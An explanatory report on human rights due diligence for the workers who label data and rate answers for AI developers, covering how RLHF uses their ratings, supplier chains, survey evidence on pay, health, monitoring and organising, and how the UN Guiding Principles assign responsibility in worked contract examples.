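# Human rights due diligence for the workers who label AI training data and rate model answers

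## Who are the workers behind AI training data, and what is human rights due diligence?

Data workers are paid to produce, label, check or rate the data that companies use to train and test AI models. They draw outlines around pedestrians for driving software, write answers for a chatbot to imitate, and judge which of two replies is better. Few work for the company whose model they help build. Most work through a supplier, a firm that sells data work to AI developers, and many have no employer and pick up tasks as freelancers on a website.

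In human rights due diligence, a company looks for harm to people in its own business and supply chain, and deals with what it finds. Whether this process reaches data workers depends a good deal on how many firms stand between them and the developer. What happens to a label or rating after a worker submits it determines whether the worker's treatment also affects the models.

### The jobs

*Development of AI*, by Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) of the International Labour Organization, describes AI development as a loop of data collection and annotation, model development, and verification, with workers intrinsic to the process. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains more precisely where workers come in for language models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, typically from the web. Data workers come in afterwards,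 when the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings.

Annotation means attaching labels to data. An annotator marks a comment as hateful, or distinguishes a cyclist from a pedestrian in a street scene. Some of this work is dull and some is grim. To train a model to write autopsy reports, workers sort and label thousands of crime scene photographs. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told the news agency AFP that they have to zoom in on the wounds and outline them (Rojas, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*).

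Other data workers receive a prompt and write the reply that a good assistant would give, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Raters judge replies that a model has produced, usually by choosing the better of two. In red-teaming, workers try to make the model fail or produce something dangerous, so that the developer can correct the fault through training. This can involve long conversations on disturbing subjects. Plaintiffs suing Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, described having to talk with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers of such topics in advance and lets them stop.

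Expert rating is the same work with a higher entry requirement. A lawyer or a doctor judges answers that a layperson could not. Experts also write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. A rubric is more useful to a developer than a single rating because other people or another model can apply it to thousands of answers.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

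Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, made raters a standard part of chatbot development. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps.

The first step is to collect judgements. The model produces two answers to the same prompt. A rater reads both and picks one, using written rater instructions on what counts as a good or bad answer. Some projects instead ask for a yes or no on a single answer, a ranking of several, or a written comment. The recorded choices are called preference data.

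Next comes the reward model. Training a chatbot involves far more answers than people could ever read, so the developer uses the preference data to train a second model that predicts what raters would choose. This reward model outputs a score r for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

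Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to give a higher probability to the choices raters made. If the rater in the example picks A, the prediction was already mostly right, so the adjustment to the scores is proportional to the remaining 0.27. If the rater picks B, the adjustment is in the opposite direction and proportional to 0.73. The choice that contradicts the current scores therefore has about 2.7 times as much effect as the one that confirms them. This effect is the same whether the rater disagreed after careful thought or misclicked because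 they were tired.

Raters often contradict each other. Lodoen and Orchard cite an agreement rate of 76% for raters whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing, and 63% for Anthropic's raters. Two people who each independently chose A with a probability of 73% would agree about 61% of the time, so 63% is roughly the rate one would expect if the typical comparison were as uncertain as the one in the example.

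In the last step, the developer uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without one, training tends to produce answers that read badly despite their high scores. No human looks at most of the answers in this step. If the raters tended to favour long replies and the reward model has learned that preference, the chatbot will start to give longer replies even to prompts that no rater saw.

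### From the developer to the worker

A task might start at OpenAI, which buys data work from Scale AI. Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks runs a crowdwork platform, a website that hands out tasks to freelancers. Remotasks offers the task to whoever is logged in and qualified, perhaps a freelancer in Nairobi. Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, reports that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. Neither company mentioned the other on its website. The projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", and some workers could not tell what the data was for or who the client was. (Scale AI has since cut back in Kenya, and labellers say that Remotasks shut them out in March 2024.) Workers who do learn the client's name have often signed an agreement not to reveal it.

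A chain can also be shorter and run through an ordinary employer. Google has hired GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, to help train its Gemini models, and GlobalLogic employs the raters, some of them in the United States. When a dispute over their conditions became public in 2025, a Google spokesman told AFP that "as the employer, GlobalLogic is responsible for the employment conditions of their workers", though Google also says it audits its subcontractors and holds them to a code of conduct. Such arrangements are common in the US, where *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, describes data workers as employed through "complex webs of contractors".

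The difference between these two chains matters legally. An outsourcing firm typically employs staff, assigns them to a client's project and pays them wages, so labour law applies to it as an employer. A crowdwork platform treats its workers as independent contractors and pays by the task or the project, sometimes only if the client accepts the result. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counts Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama as outsourcing firms, and Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI as platforms. This classification is rough. Privacy International treats Appen as a platform, and Appen calls its workers "contributors", so a worker's contract is a better guide to their legal status than how the firm is classified.

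Silva found at least 30 suppliers of data work for five AI developers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Amazon used 18 of them, Google and Microsoft used 15 each, and many suppliers worked for more than one company. The list comes from public sources and is probably incomplete, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the US, though much of the labour is done elsewhere.

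Suppliers mostly depend on AI developers more than developers depend on them. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has published how many freelancers lost work. Some developers also own part of a supplier. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google, a large Scale customer, then moved to cut its ties. A developer this important to a supplier has what the human rights literature calls leverage, the ability to change another party's harmful practices, whether or not the developer uses it.

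### The market in late 2026

The money has moved towards experts. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment site for software engineers, now supplies professionals to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its chief executive announced on 10 November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year before (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, of which about 91% came from companies that build AI models and about two-thirds went to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of a report by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

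At the top of the pay range, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But these jobs are gigs too, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid experts as expendable.

Low-paid data work has not gone away. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026), from November, follows a student in Yaoundé who spends his evenings annotating in an internet café that relies on an old generator during power cuts. Many well-educated young people there work for international platforms at very low pay. In March, Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still doing underpaid training work. The low-paid tier therefore includes graduates as well as unskilled workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed data workers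 from 30 countries, told AFP that they typically earn little for their level of education and that most live in low-wage countries.

Developers have found ways to train with fewer human ratings per answer. One is AI feedback, in which a model rates the answers, usually following written principles. Another is automatic checking, in which a program tests whether code runs or a sum is right. This year Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds replicas of office software where AI agents practise tasks, and some researchers expect such environments to replace some human feedback. People still have to write the principles, design the tasks and find out when the automatic grader is wrong. Mercor's revenue grew by 70% in a year while these methods were spreading, so demand for that kind of work has not collapsed, but this growth is not evidence of what is happening to routine annotation.

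Nobody has counted the workforce. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, puts it at "millions", disproportionately in the Global South, and Rojas uses the same word. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* attributes a much higher estimate, 150 to 430 million "data laborers", to the World Bank. This misreads the World Bank's figure of as many as 435 million, which covered online gig workers of every kind, as The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023) reports.

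Suppliers' own figures are of little use for counting these workers. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to an excerpt on the research blog beSpacific. Amazon advertises 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, the platform it launched in 2005. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network. These figures can't be added together, because people sign up in several places (a Venezuelan labeller whom Rojas interviewed works for five platforms) and not everyone who signs up is working. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors on a given day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). They make up about 0.6% of its network and share a little over $4 million, or more than $130 each.

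Estimates of the market's value are just as uncertain. The consultancy Grand View Research valued the whole data-labelling sector at $3.8 billion in 2024. A study for Scale AI by Oxford Economics (2025) valued the American part alone at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion for the same year. By June 2026, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, more than half of Grand View's estimate for the whole sector in 2024.

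### Human rights due diligence

In business, due diligence ordinarily means checking for risks to oneself, as a buyer does before acquiring a firm. Human rights due diligence is about risks to other people. Amazon's cloud marketplace, where customers can hire data-work suppliers, illustrates the gap. Silva found that Amazon screens these suppliers for cybersecurity and for whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and found no indication that it screens for labour conditions. (Amazon replied that its supply chain standards, which require safe and respectful treatment of workers, apply to all its suppliers.)

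The process has four steps, and a company is supposed to keep repeating them:

1. Assess. The company finds out where its own activities, or those of the firms it buys from, harm people's rights or could do so. A developer would need to know who rates its models, through which suppliers, and on what terms.
2. Act. It uses the findings to prevent or end the harm. If raters were working unpaid because the time allowed for each task was too short, the developer might change the deadline or the price in its contract.
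3. Track. It checks whether the change worked, which in this case means asking the raters as well as the supplier.
4. Communicate. It tells the people affected, and the public, what it found and did.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out this process as a non-binding standard. The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. The directive is law, and member states must write its duties into their national statutes.

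Other countries have passed or proposed similar laws. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, examined more than a dozen and concluded that some apply to AI companies, but with notable gaps. For example, many of these laws focus on physical goods, while rating a chatbot's answers is a service.

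## What are their pay and working conditions, and which human rights are at stake?

Surveys of data workers are better evidence that a condition exists than of how common it is, because nobody has a list of these workers from which to draw a random sample. Researchers find respondents through platforms, unions and social media, and each route biases the sample. A union's questionnaire probably attracts people with a grievance, while a survey that recruits on a platform misses everyone the platform has already removed.

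### What the surveys found

Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates platforms on how they treat workers, surveyed 752 people in 94 countries, many of them freelancers in fields such as illustration. Its figure of $2.15 an hour covers only the 250 respondents, in 51 countries, who did small data tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. They spent an average of 23.5 hours a week on these platforms. Of those hours, 6.3 (about 27%) were unpaid, mostly because workers were looking for work or taking qualification tests. They earned an average of $50.30 a week, which is $2.92 per paid hour, or roughly $2.15 per hour when unpaid hours are included.

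The true average may well be lower. Fairwork spread its sample for each global platform roughly evenly across the continents, which probably overrepresents workers in rich countries. It also excluded workers with less than a month's experience, who are likely to spend the most time on unpaid tests.

In the latest round, Fairwork (2025) surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, again including other kinds of freelancers. Cloudwork, meaning any platform work done remotely, was the main source of income for 58%. About 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment, and only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. Fairwork does not present the sample as representative.

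AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks, so the respondents were self-selected, and AWU-CWA, which co-wrote the study, is a union trying to organise these workers. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year for someone who works every week. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Some of the study's percentages conflict, but not by enough to affect the overall findings. For example, the total given for workers who worry about their finances "often" or "sometimes" is 86%, but the separate figures for the two groups add up to 89%.

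Most of the African evidence comes from people who have left the industry. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, and five of the paper's eight authors are union officers. They mapped 17 outsourcing firms, ten of which now operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. The map is more useful for the firms' locations than for their sizes, since it lists just over three million employees for Africashore, an implausible figure that exceeds Walmart's workforce.

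The union then circulated a questionnaire, and 81 people answered. At the time, 67 were out of work, and nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya. All but three had been content moderators, who check social media posts against a platform's rules, and 18 of the moderators had also labelled data. Moderators' decisions often become training data for automatic filters, but moderating differs from rating a chatbot's answers and involves more disturbing material. Of the 56 people who gave a salary, 47 earned $500 a month or less. The average in Kenya is $590.

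Two GIZ reports from February 2026 rely on testimony and earlier research. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* draws on expert interviews and on consultations in Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. *Engineered Precarities*, which covers the software that suppliers use to manage workers, draws on the same project. The reports cannot show what share of workers a problem affects. They are most useful for understanding how suppliers pay and monitor workers. For example, some workers have to reach 98% to 99% accuracy, and the bonuses they lose for missing a target can make up 50% to 70% of their total pay.

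### From a task rate to an hourly wage

Kirn Gill II, who rates search results in Missouri for the supplier Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he earned $14 an hour. The state minimum was then $13.75. Suppose that a freelancer in Missouri gets the same rate in the form of $1.40 per comparison, with each comparison taking six minutes. She does 29 hours of comparisons a week, the median in the US survey. She also waits three hours for tasks to appear, as about two-thirds of respondents do at a minimum, and spends an hour on an unpaid qualification test. The client rejects 5% of her work and doesn't pay for it. (The test and the rejection rate are assumptions.)

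She completes 290 comparisons, worth $406. After rejections she receives $385.70, for 33 hours at the computer:

effective wage = nominal wage × share of work accepted × paid hours / all hours

$14 × 0.95 × 29/33 = $11.69

This is about $2 below the minimum wage at the time, which was due to rise to $15 at the end of 2025. According to MIT's Living Wage Calculator, a living wage, which covers a decent standard of living, is roughly $20 an hour for a single adult without children in Missouri. To reach it with the same unpaid time and rejections, she would need a nominal rate of about $24 an hour, or $2.40 per comparison. If 27% of her time were unpaid, as in Fairwork's 2023 survey, she would make $9.71 an hour at her original rate.

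A platform that leaves waiting time unpaid would not be breaking minimum wage law if its workers are independent contractors, because the law does not cover them. An employer that did the same to its staff would have a much weaker legal position. Only 22 people in the US survey had ever worked out their effective wage, and 16 of them believed it had been below the minimum for some period.

Time limits can cut pay further. One Telus rater said the system pays only for the estimated time, so someone who spends ten minutes on a video allotted five earns half the advertised rate. A former worker on Outlier, another platform, had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing for that time if the attempt failed.

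### Is pay above the local norm enough?

People usually defend low-paid data work by saying that it beats the local alternatives. A wage that seems shockingly low in San Francisco may be good in Cairo, and workers who take the job presumably prefer it to their other options. If campaigners force pay up, the buyer may go elsewhere and leave the workers with only those options.

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) covers several hundred Egyptian platform workers, who reported earning an average of $1.22 an hour, compared with a national average of $1.01. Their platform income was only about $59 a month, less than half the minimum wage of roughly $147, because they spent about 12 hours a week on the platforms and the minimum wage is for a full-time job. At 40 hours a week, the same hourly rate would come to about $211 a month, which is also more than the average Egyptian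 salary of $195.

Workers also have some reason to fear that buyers will leave. Gill expected Telus to drop him once Missouri's minimum wage rose. According to GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), after moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions, Meta moved the work to Ghana and more than 180 people were left without recourse.

Under Article 7 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, pay must provide workers with "a decent living for themselves and their families". This standard depends on the cost of living, and local wages can fall short of it. If most jobs in a city pay too little to feed a family, a job that pays 20% more may still pay too little. A worker's decision to accept that job shows that the alternatives are worse, but doesn't show that the pay is enough to live on. The UN committee that monitors the treaty also applies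 Article 7 to the self-employed, so calling a worker a freelancer does not remove the right.

Data work does not always pay above the norm. Most of the Kenyan respondents earned less than the national average, and the union officers who co-wrote the paper all have degrees. When Fairwork asked workers which right mattered most to them, the most common answer was getting at least the local minimum wage, given by a third of the 448 who replied.

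The main empirical question is how much demand would fall if pay rose, and we can't tell from these surveys. But whether the work moves to another country depends on who raises the price. A supplier that raises its price alone can lose the contract to a cheaper one abroad. If the developer sets a minimum for all its suppliers, it gains much less by moving the work, though it could still automate it.

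The other difficulty is the number of hours worked. A platform that gives someone 12 hours of work a week can hardly owe them a full living income, and many people want only 12 hours. But it can pay a living rate for every hour it takes up, including tests and compulsory waiting. That seems the most sensible way to apply a living wage to freelancers. It still would not guarantee a full living income for the three-quarters of Egyptian respondents who depend on platforms to pay their bills.

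Pay differs widely between countries. According to GIZ, contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned under $2. Article 7 also includes a right to equal pay for work of equal value, but governments generally apply that right within one country's labour market. A gap this large is hard to defend as fair, but it is a weaker basis for a rights claim than pay too low to live on.

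### Unstable work, and why people still want it

Alejandra (not her real name), a Peruvian whom Fairwork interviewed, worked six to nine hours a day on Appen and hoped to make $10 to $15, but on some days she made $1 or $3. In September 2024 she earned $30, the daily maximum on her project, and found her account deactivated the next morning. The platform's automated reply listed possible reasons, none of which she thought applied to her. Four months later she still had no explanation.

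In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said workers never learn why they were suspended. Another worker described a man who lost access to nearly $1,000 in his account and got it back two years later.

Expert work pays far more but is not necessarily steadier. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for civil rights attorneys, an attorney would earn in one hour as much as Fairwork's data workers earned in eight weeks. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 advertisements between March and July 2025 for the platform Mindrift, which invites people to "get paid for your expertise". Many of those who joined went weeks or months without a task. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters wanted biology experts, who ended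 up on the same tasks as people without a degree. A lack of tasks reduces a practising lawyer's extra income, but it could leave Alejandra, who began with Appen as her main source of income, unable to pay a bill.

A shortage of tasks makes a job poor, but it is hard to call it a breach of a right. The right to work includes protection against unfair dismissal, and a platform that stops offering tasks hasn't formally dismissed anyone. Withholding money for completed work, however, violates the right to fair wages, whatever the contract calls the worker. Unpaid tests fall between these two cases. A short test is a normal part of applying for a job, but repeated tests are unpaid labour if they take up hours every month or produce labels the client can use.

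Even so, many workers like the arrangement. Respondents in the US valued working from home and choosing their own hours, and a third reported a disability. One switched to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse long-term symptoms each time. Others fit the work around childcare, or have made friends through it. Fairwork's respondents also praised the flexibility, and a Brazilian who complained at length about Mechanical Turk still considered it the best platform of its kind. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform data workers in Europe, which found many highly educated people on the margins of the ordinary labour market, such as migrants and carers.

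If a company responded to these findings by imposing fixed office shifts, it would harm some of the workers it meant to help. But companies can offer flexible hours without unpaid waiting or unexplained suspensions. Workers also have less control over their hours than they appear to have when good tasks can appear at 3 am and vanish within minutes, as they do on Mechanical Turk.

### Disturbing content and the right to health

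The same UN treaty protects health in Article 12 and safe working conditions in Article 7. The main risk for data workers is psychological. Moderators and people who train safety filters may see killings, child abuse and animal cruelty for hours a day, and GIZ reports post-traumatic stress, depression, insomnia and, in some cases, suicide attempts. GIZ consulted former moderators without a comparison group, so its findings can't show how much of this the work caused. The African questionnaire also had no comparison group. Of the 63 people who answered its question about challenges, 86% reported high emotional stress and 75% reported a lack of psychological support.

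The US survey gives more detail on precautions. Of the respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive content. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for such material. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign, and a Telus worker feared that opting out would leave her with no tasks.

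Distressing work breaches workers' rights when it exposes them to a known danger without reasonable precautions, such as limits on exposure, proper counselling and a way to refuse tasks without losing income. Such work is not in itself a breach, since police officers and pathologists do it too, and someone has to check a model's answers about suicide. Workers must also be able to use the counselling in practice. GIZ heard that in Indonesia, breaks for mental health count against workers' productivity scores unless they make up the time with unpaid overtime.

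### Monitoring and the right to privacy

Suppliers check who is doing a task and how fast. GIZ lists webcam feeds, keystroke and mouse tracking, identity documents and screening for mental health problems. One person it interviewed had been observed at home for two years. Some companies have ways to detect and penalise workers who cover the camera. A survey in 15 EU states found such intrusive management widespread among online platform workers in general, according to Eurofound's *Use of algorithmic management tools, by sociodemographic group (%)* (2026).

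The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with a person's privacy or home. The usual test is whether the interference serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary. Recording how long a task took easily meets this test. An identity check at login probably does too, since people sell and share accounts. A camera that runs all day in someone's bedroom is much harder to justify, particularly when a supplier could check the quality of the labels instead. Contractors who work on Google's help pages for Accenture won a ban on keystroke and mouse monitoring in their 2024 union contract, which suggests that an outsourcing firm can operate without such monitoring.

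Some workers also supply their own faces and voices as data. A Colombian worker on Clickworker worried that the submitted photos and videos would be used for purposes other than the stated one, and a Brazilian worker who recorded hand gestures for a webcam did not know whether the recordings would be used to train an AI. Workers' consent is weak when they do not know how their data will be used, and higher pay would not change that.

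### Secrecy and the right to organise

Both UN treaties protect the right to form and join trade unions. Data workers find it hard to organise even when no one opposes them, because they work alone, in different countries, and often for several platforms at once. These practical obstacles do not violate anyone's rights.

Retaliating against workers who speak up or organize violates their rights. In the African questionnaire, 83% of those who answered the question about challenges named fear of reprisal for speaking up. In Kenya, 43 moderators sued Meta, alleging that they had lost their jobs with its supplier Sama and been blacklisted because they tried to form a union. Egyptian platform workers told Raymond and colleagues about a group who complained together about a lower pay rate and "took a ban".

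Non-disclosure agreements make this worse when they cover the job as well as the unreleased model, which a company may have good reason to keep secret. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that managers use confidentiality clauses to stop even informal conversations about distress. Workers who can't tell each other what they earn or how the work affects them can't bargain over these things either. A US worker also complained that she couldn't describe her job properly on her CV, but that is a nuisance rather than a human rights violation.

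Workers have won changes where they have managed to organise. In 2023, with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, Google's search raters received their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14.

### When does bad work become forced labour?

Low pay alone does not make data work forced labour, although campaigners sometimes describe the work as modern slavery. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that someone has not offered to do voluntarily and that another person extracts under threat of a penalty. Poverty alone does not meet this definition, even if it leaves a person with little choice, and most freelancers are free to quit.

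Compulsory overtime in an outsourcing centre may amount to forced labour. The ILO's committee of experts concluded in 2007 that exploitation goes beyond poor conditions when an employer uses workers' vulnerability to impose work under the threat of dismissal or of pay below the minimum wage. GIZ describes suppliers that require unpaid overtime from staff who miss their quotas and dismiss those who keep missing them. In the African questionnaire, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% worked that long. These findings warrant investigation, but to establish forced labour an investigator would have to find out what happens to staff who refuse the extra hours, and whether their normal hours earn them the minimum wage.

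## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of an AI company whose raters work for someone else?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, an AI company that uses the work of a supplier's raters has a responsibility to them, separate from the supplier's own responsibility for how it treats them. What the company has to do depends on its own part in any harm to the raters. Google's spokesman was instead stating the usual position in labour law when he said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for its raters' conditions.

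### Which companies and which harms count

The UN published the 31 Guiding Principles with an official commentary, and Principles 11 to 24 set out what companies should do. The basic rule, in Principle 11, is that companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility applies in addition to national law, even where a government fails to enforce that law. A developer therefore can't answer a complaint about pay by showing that the supplier's contracts are legal in Kenya. The rights covered include those in the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, such as decent pay, health, privacy and the freedom to organise.

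Under Principle 14, the responsibility to respect human rights applies to companies "regardless of their size, sector, operational context, ownership and structure". A small company can use simpler procedures, but the severity of the possible harm matters more than the company's size. The UN human rights office's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), gives the example of a firm of fewer than ten people that trades minerals from a conflict zone. A start-up of nine engineers that buys labels for images of child abuse is much like that firm, because it is small but its business can involve severe harm to people.

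Principle 13 extends the responsibility to harm that is "directly linked" to a company's products by its business relationships. Despite the word "directly", several firms can stand between the company and the person harmed, because the guide includes indirect relationships beyond the first supplier. If a Remotasks freelancer's ratings help train an OpenAI model, OpenAI is linked to how Remotasks treats that freelancer, even if the two companies have never signed a contract.

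Under Principle 17, a company should look for such harm through due diligence, starting as early as possible, because contract terms can already raise or lower the risk. A company with too many suppliers to examine can begin where the risk is greatest. This is unlikely to excuse a developer from knowing who its direct suppliers are, since even Amazon had only 18 in SOMO's sample. Under Principle 18, the company should also consult the people who may be affected.

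### Causing, contributing and being linked

A company can be involved in harm in three ways, and Principles 19 and 22 attach different duties to each.

| Involvement | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| It contributes to harm, alongside or through someone else | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Yes, directly or together with others |
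| It does neither, but the harm is directly linked to its products | Use its leverage to get the responsible firm to prevent or reduce the harm | No, though it may choose to help |

In the guide's examples, a restaurant causes harm if it routinely discriminates against customers. A buyer contributes to harm if it changes its requirements at the last minute without adjusting deadlines or prices, which pushes its supplier to breach labour standards. A retailer is linked to harm, without causing or contributing to it, if its supplier breaks their contract by giving embroidery to children working at home.

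Remedy can mean compensation, an apology or a change that stops the harm from recurring. In practice, the most important distinction is between contributing to harm and being linked to it, because it decides whether a company owes a remedy to people who have already been harmed.

### A contract for 500,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer pays a supplier 80 cents per comparison, or $400,000 for 500,000 of them. The supplier pays its freelancers 30 cents each. A comparison takes six minutes, so they earn $3 for an hour of comparisons. But they spend a fifth of their time on unpaid tests and waiting, so they earn $2.40 an hour overall. A living income where they live requires $4 an hour.

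The job takes 62,500 hours, including unpaid time. At $4 an hour, the raters would receive $250,000. They receive $150,000, which is $100,000 less, or 20 cents less per comparison.

This can be an adverse impact even if the job is better than the raters' alternatives. The guide defines an adverse impact as an action that "removes or reduces" someone's ability to enjoy a right, and its examples include exposing factory workers to hazards without safety equipment. Those workers may also have preferred the factory to unemployment, so the baseline for comparison must be decent working conditions. The same should hold for pay.

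In the first version of the story, the developer doesn't know what the raters are paid because it never asked. The supplier causes the underpayment, and the developer is directly linked to it because the raters' comparisons go into the developer's reward model. The price was high enough for the supplier to pay a living rate and still keep $150,000, so the supplier owes the raters $100,000. The developer owes them nothing, but it should now press the supplier to pay them more.

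The developer's ignorance is a failure in itself, because due diligence would have included asking about the raters' pay. The guide is more lenient about abuses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but journalists and researchers have reported low pay in data work for years. Experts could disagree about whether this failure means the developer contributed to the underpayment or is only linked to it. According to the commentary, a company's "activities" include omissions, so a lawyer for the raters could argue that the developer helped the underpayment continue by not asking. The developer could reply that this reading would nearly eliminate the linked category, since most companies linked to abuse could have done more to find it. That reply is much stronger for a first contract than for one the developer renews on the same terms after a rater has told it about the pay.

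Now suppose the developer sets the price at 45 cents and refuses to negotiate. The whole contract is worth $225,000, less than the $250,000 the raters alone should receive. No supplier could pay them properly out of that money, so the developer contributes to the harm. The supplier, which accepted the contract and keeps $75,000 of it, still causes the harm.

The developer and the supplier now both owe a remedy, and the Principles contain no formula for dividing it. One possible starting point is that $25,000 of the shortfall would remain even if the supplier kept nothing. Since the supplier has costs to cover, the developer's fair share is more than $25,000.

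A price of 60 cents would be harder to judge. It would leave the supplier $50,000 after paying workers a living wage, and whether this is enough depends on costs that the developer may not know. If the developer instead held an auction and accepted the lowest of ten bids, it would not set the price, but the bidders would know that the cheapest wins. Some experts would say that the developer contributes to any resulting harm, while others would see ordinary competition among suppliers who are free to bid higher. The Principles do not specify how much pressure a buyer must exert to count as contributing.

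In the third version, the price is 80 cents again, but a week before the work starts the developer cuts the time allowed from six minutes to three. It pays by the allotted minute, so the price falls to 40 cents. The supplier also pays its raters by the allotted minute, so it cuts their rate to 15 cents. If a careful comparison still takes six minutes, the raters earn $1.20 an hour and the shortfall grows from $100,000 to $175,000.

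This case almost exactly matches the guide's example of a late change that pushes a supplier into breaching labour standards, so the developer contributes to the harm. It should restore the time or the money, and help to make up at least the $75,000 the raters lost because of its change.

Good intentions don't settle whether the developer is merely linked to the abuse, even if its own staff tried the task and finished in under three minutes. The guide describes a company as merely linked to a supplier's abuse where the abuse happened "without any intended or unintended pressure" from the company. Experts could still disagree about a developer that tested the new limit with raters, found it comfortable, and learned later that people with slow connections were losing pay. That developer did create the pressure, but it also did much of what due diligence is for. It should change the limit once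 it learns that raters are losing pay.

Finally, suppose the developer drops the supplier, opens its own platform and pays freelancers 30 cents directly. It now causes the harm and owes the full $100,000, even though the raters are freelancers.

A rater who works for five platforms is a harder case. None of them alone determines whether she has enough to live on, and each could say it is at most one contributor among several. Paying a living rate for every hour worked mostly avoids this problem, because each platform is then responsible for the hours it uses.

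### What to fix first, and how to get a supplier to change

If a company finds more problems than it can deal with at once, Principle 24 says it should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to repair if it waited. The UN judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they can be restored to their earlier position. Harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

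Suppose a developer finds 2,000 raters earning $2.40 an hour instead of $4, and 40 people labelling images of child abuse without counselling or limits on exposure. The developer should protect the 40 first and then deal with the pay, because back pay can repair much of the damage from underpayment but money may not repair lasting trauma.

Principle 24 sets the order in which a company should address harms only when it can't address them all at once. Ranking by severity could postpone action on raters' low wages indefinitely, because an AI company's products may also endanger users' lives or help governments spy on people. But a large developer would struggle to explain why raising a task rate had to wait, since the people who negotiate data contracts are rarely the ones who test a chatbot's answers about suicide.

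A company's leverage over a supplier depends on, among other things, the terms of the contract, how much of the supplier's business the company provides, and what rewards it can offer for better treatment of workers. In the invented contract at 80 cents, the developer could require the supplier to pay raters at least 50 cents per comparison, which would bring their real earnings to $4 an hour. If the supplier kept its full share, the price would rise by $100,000, or 25%.

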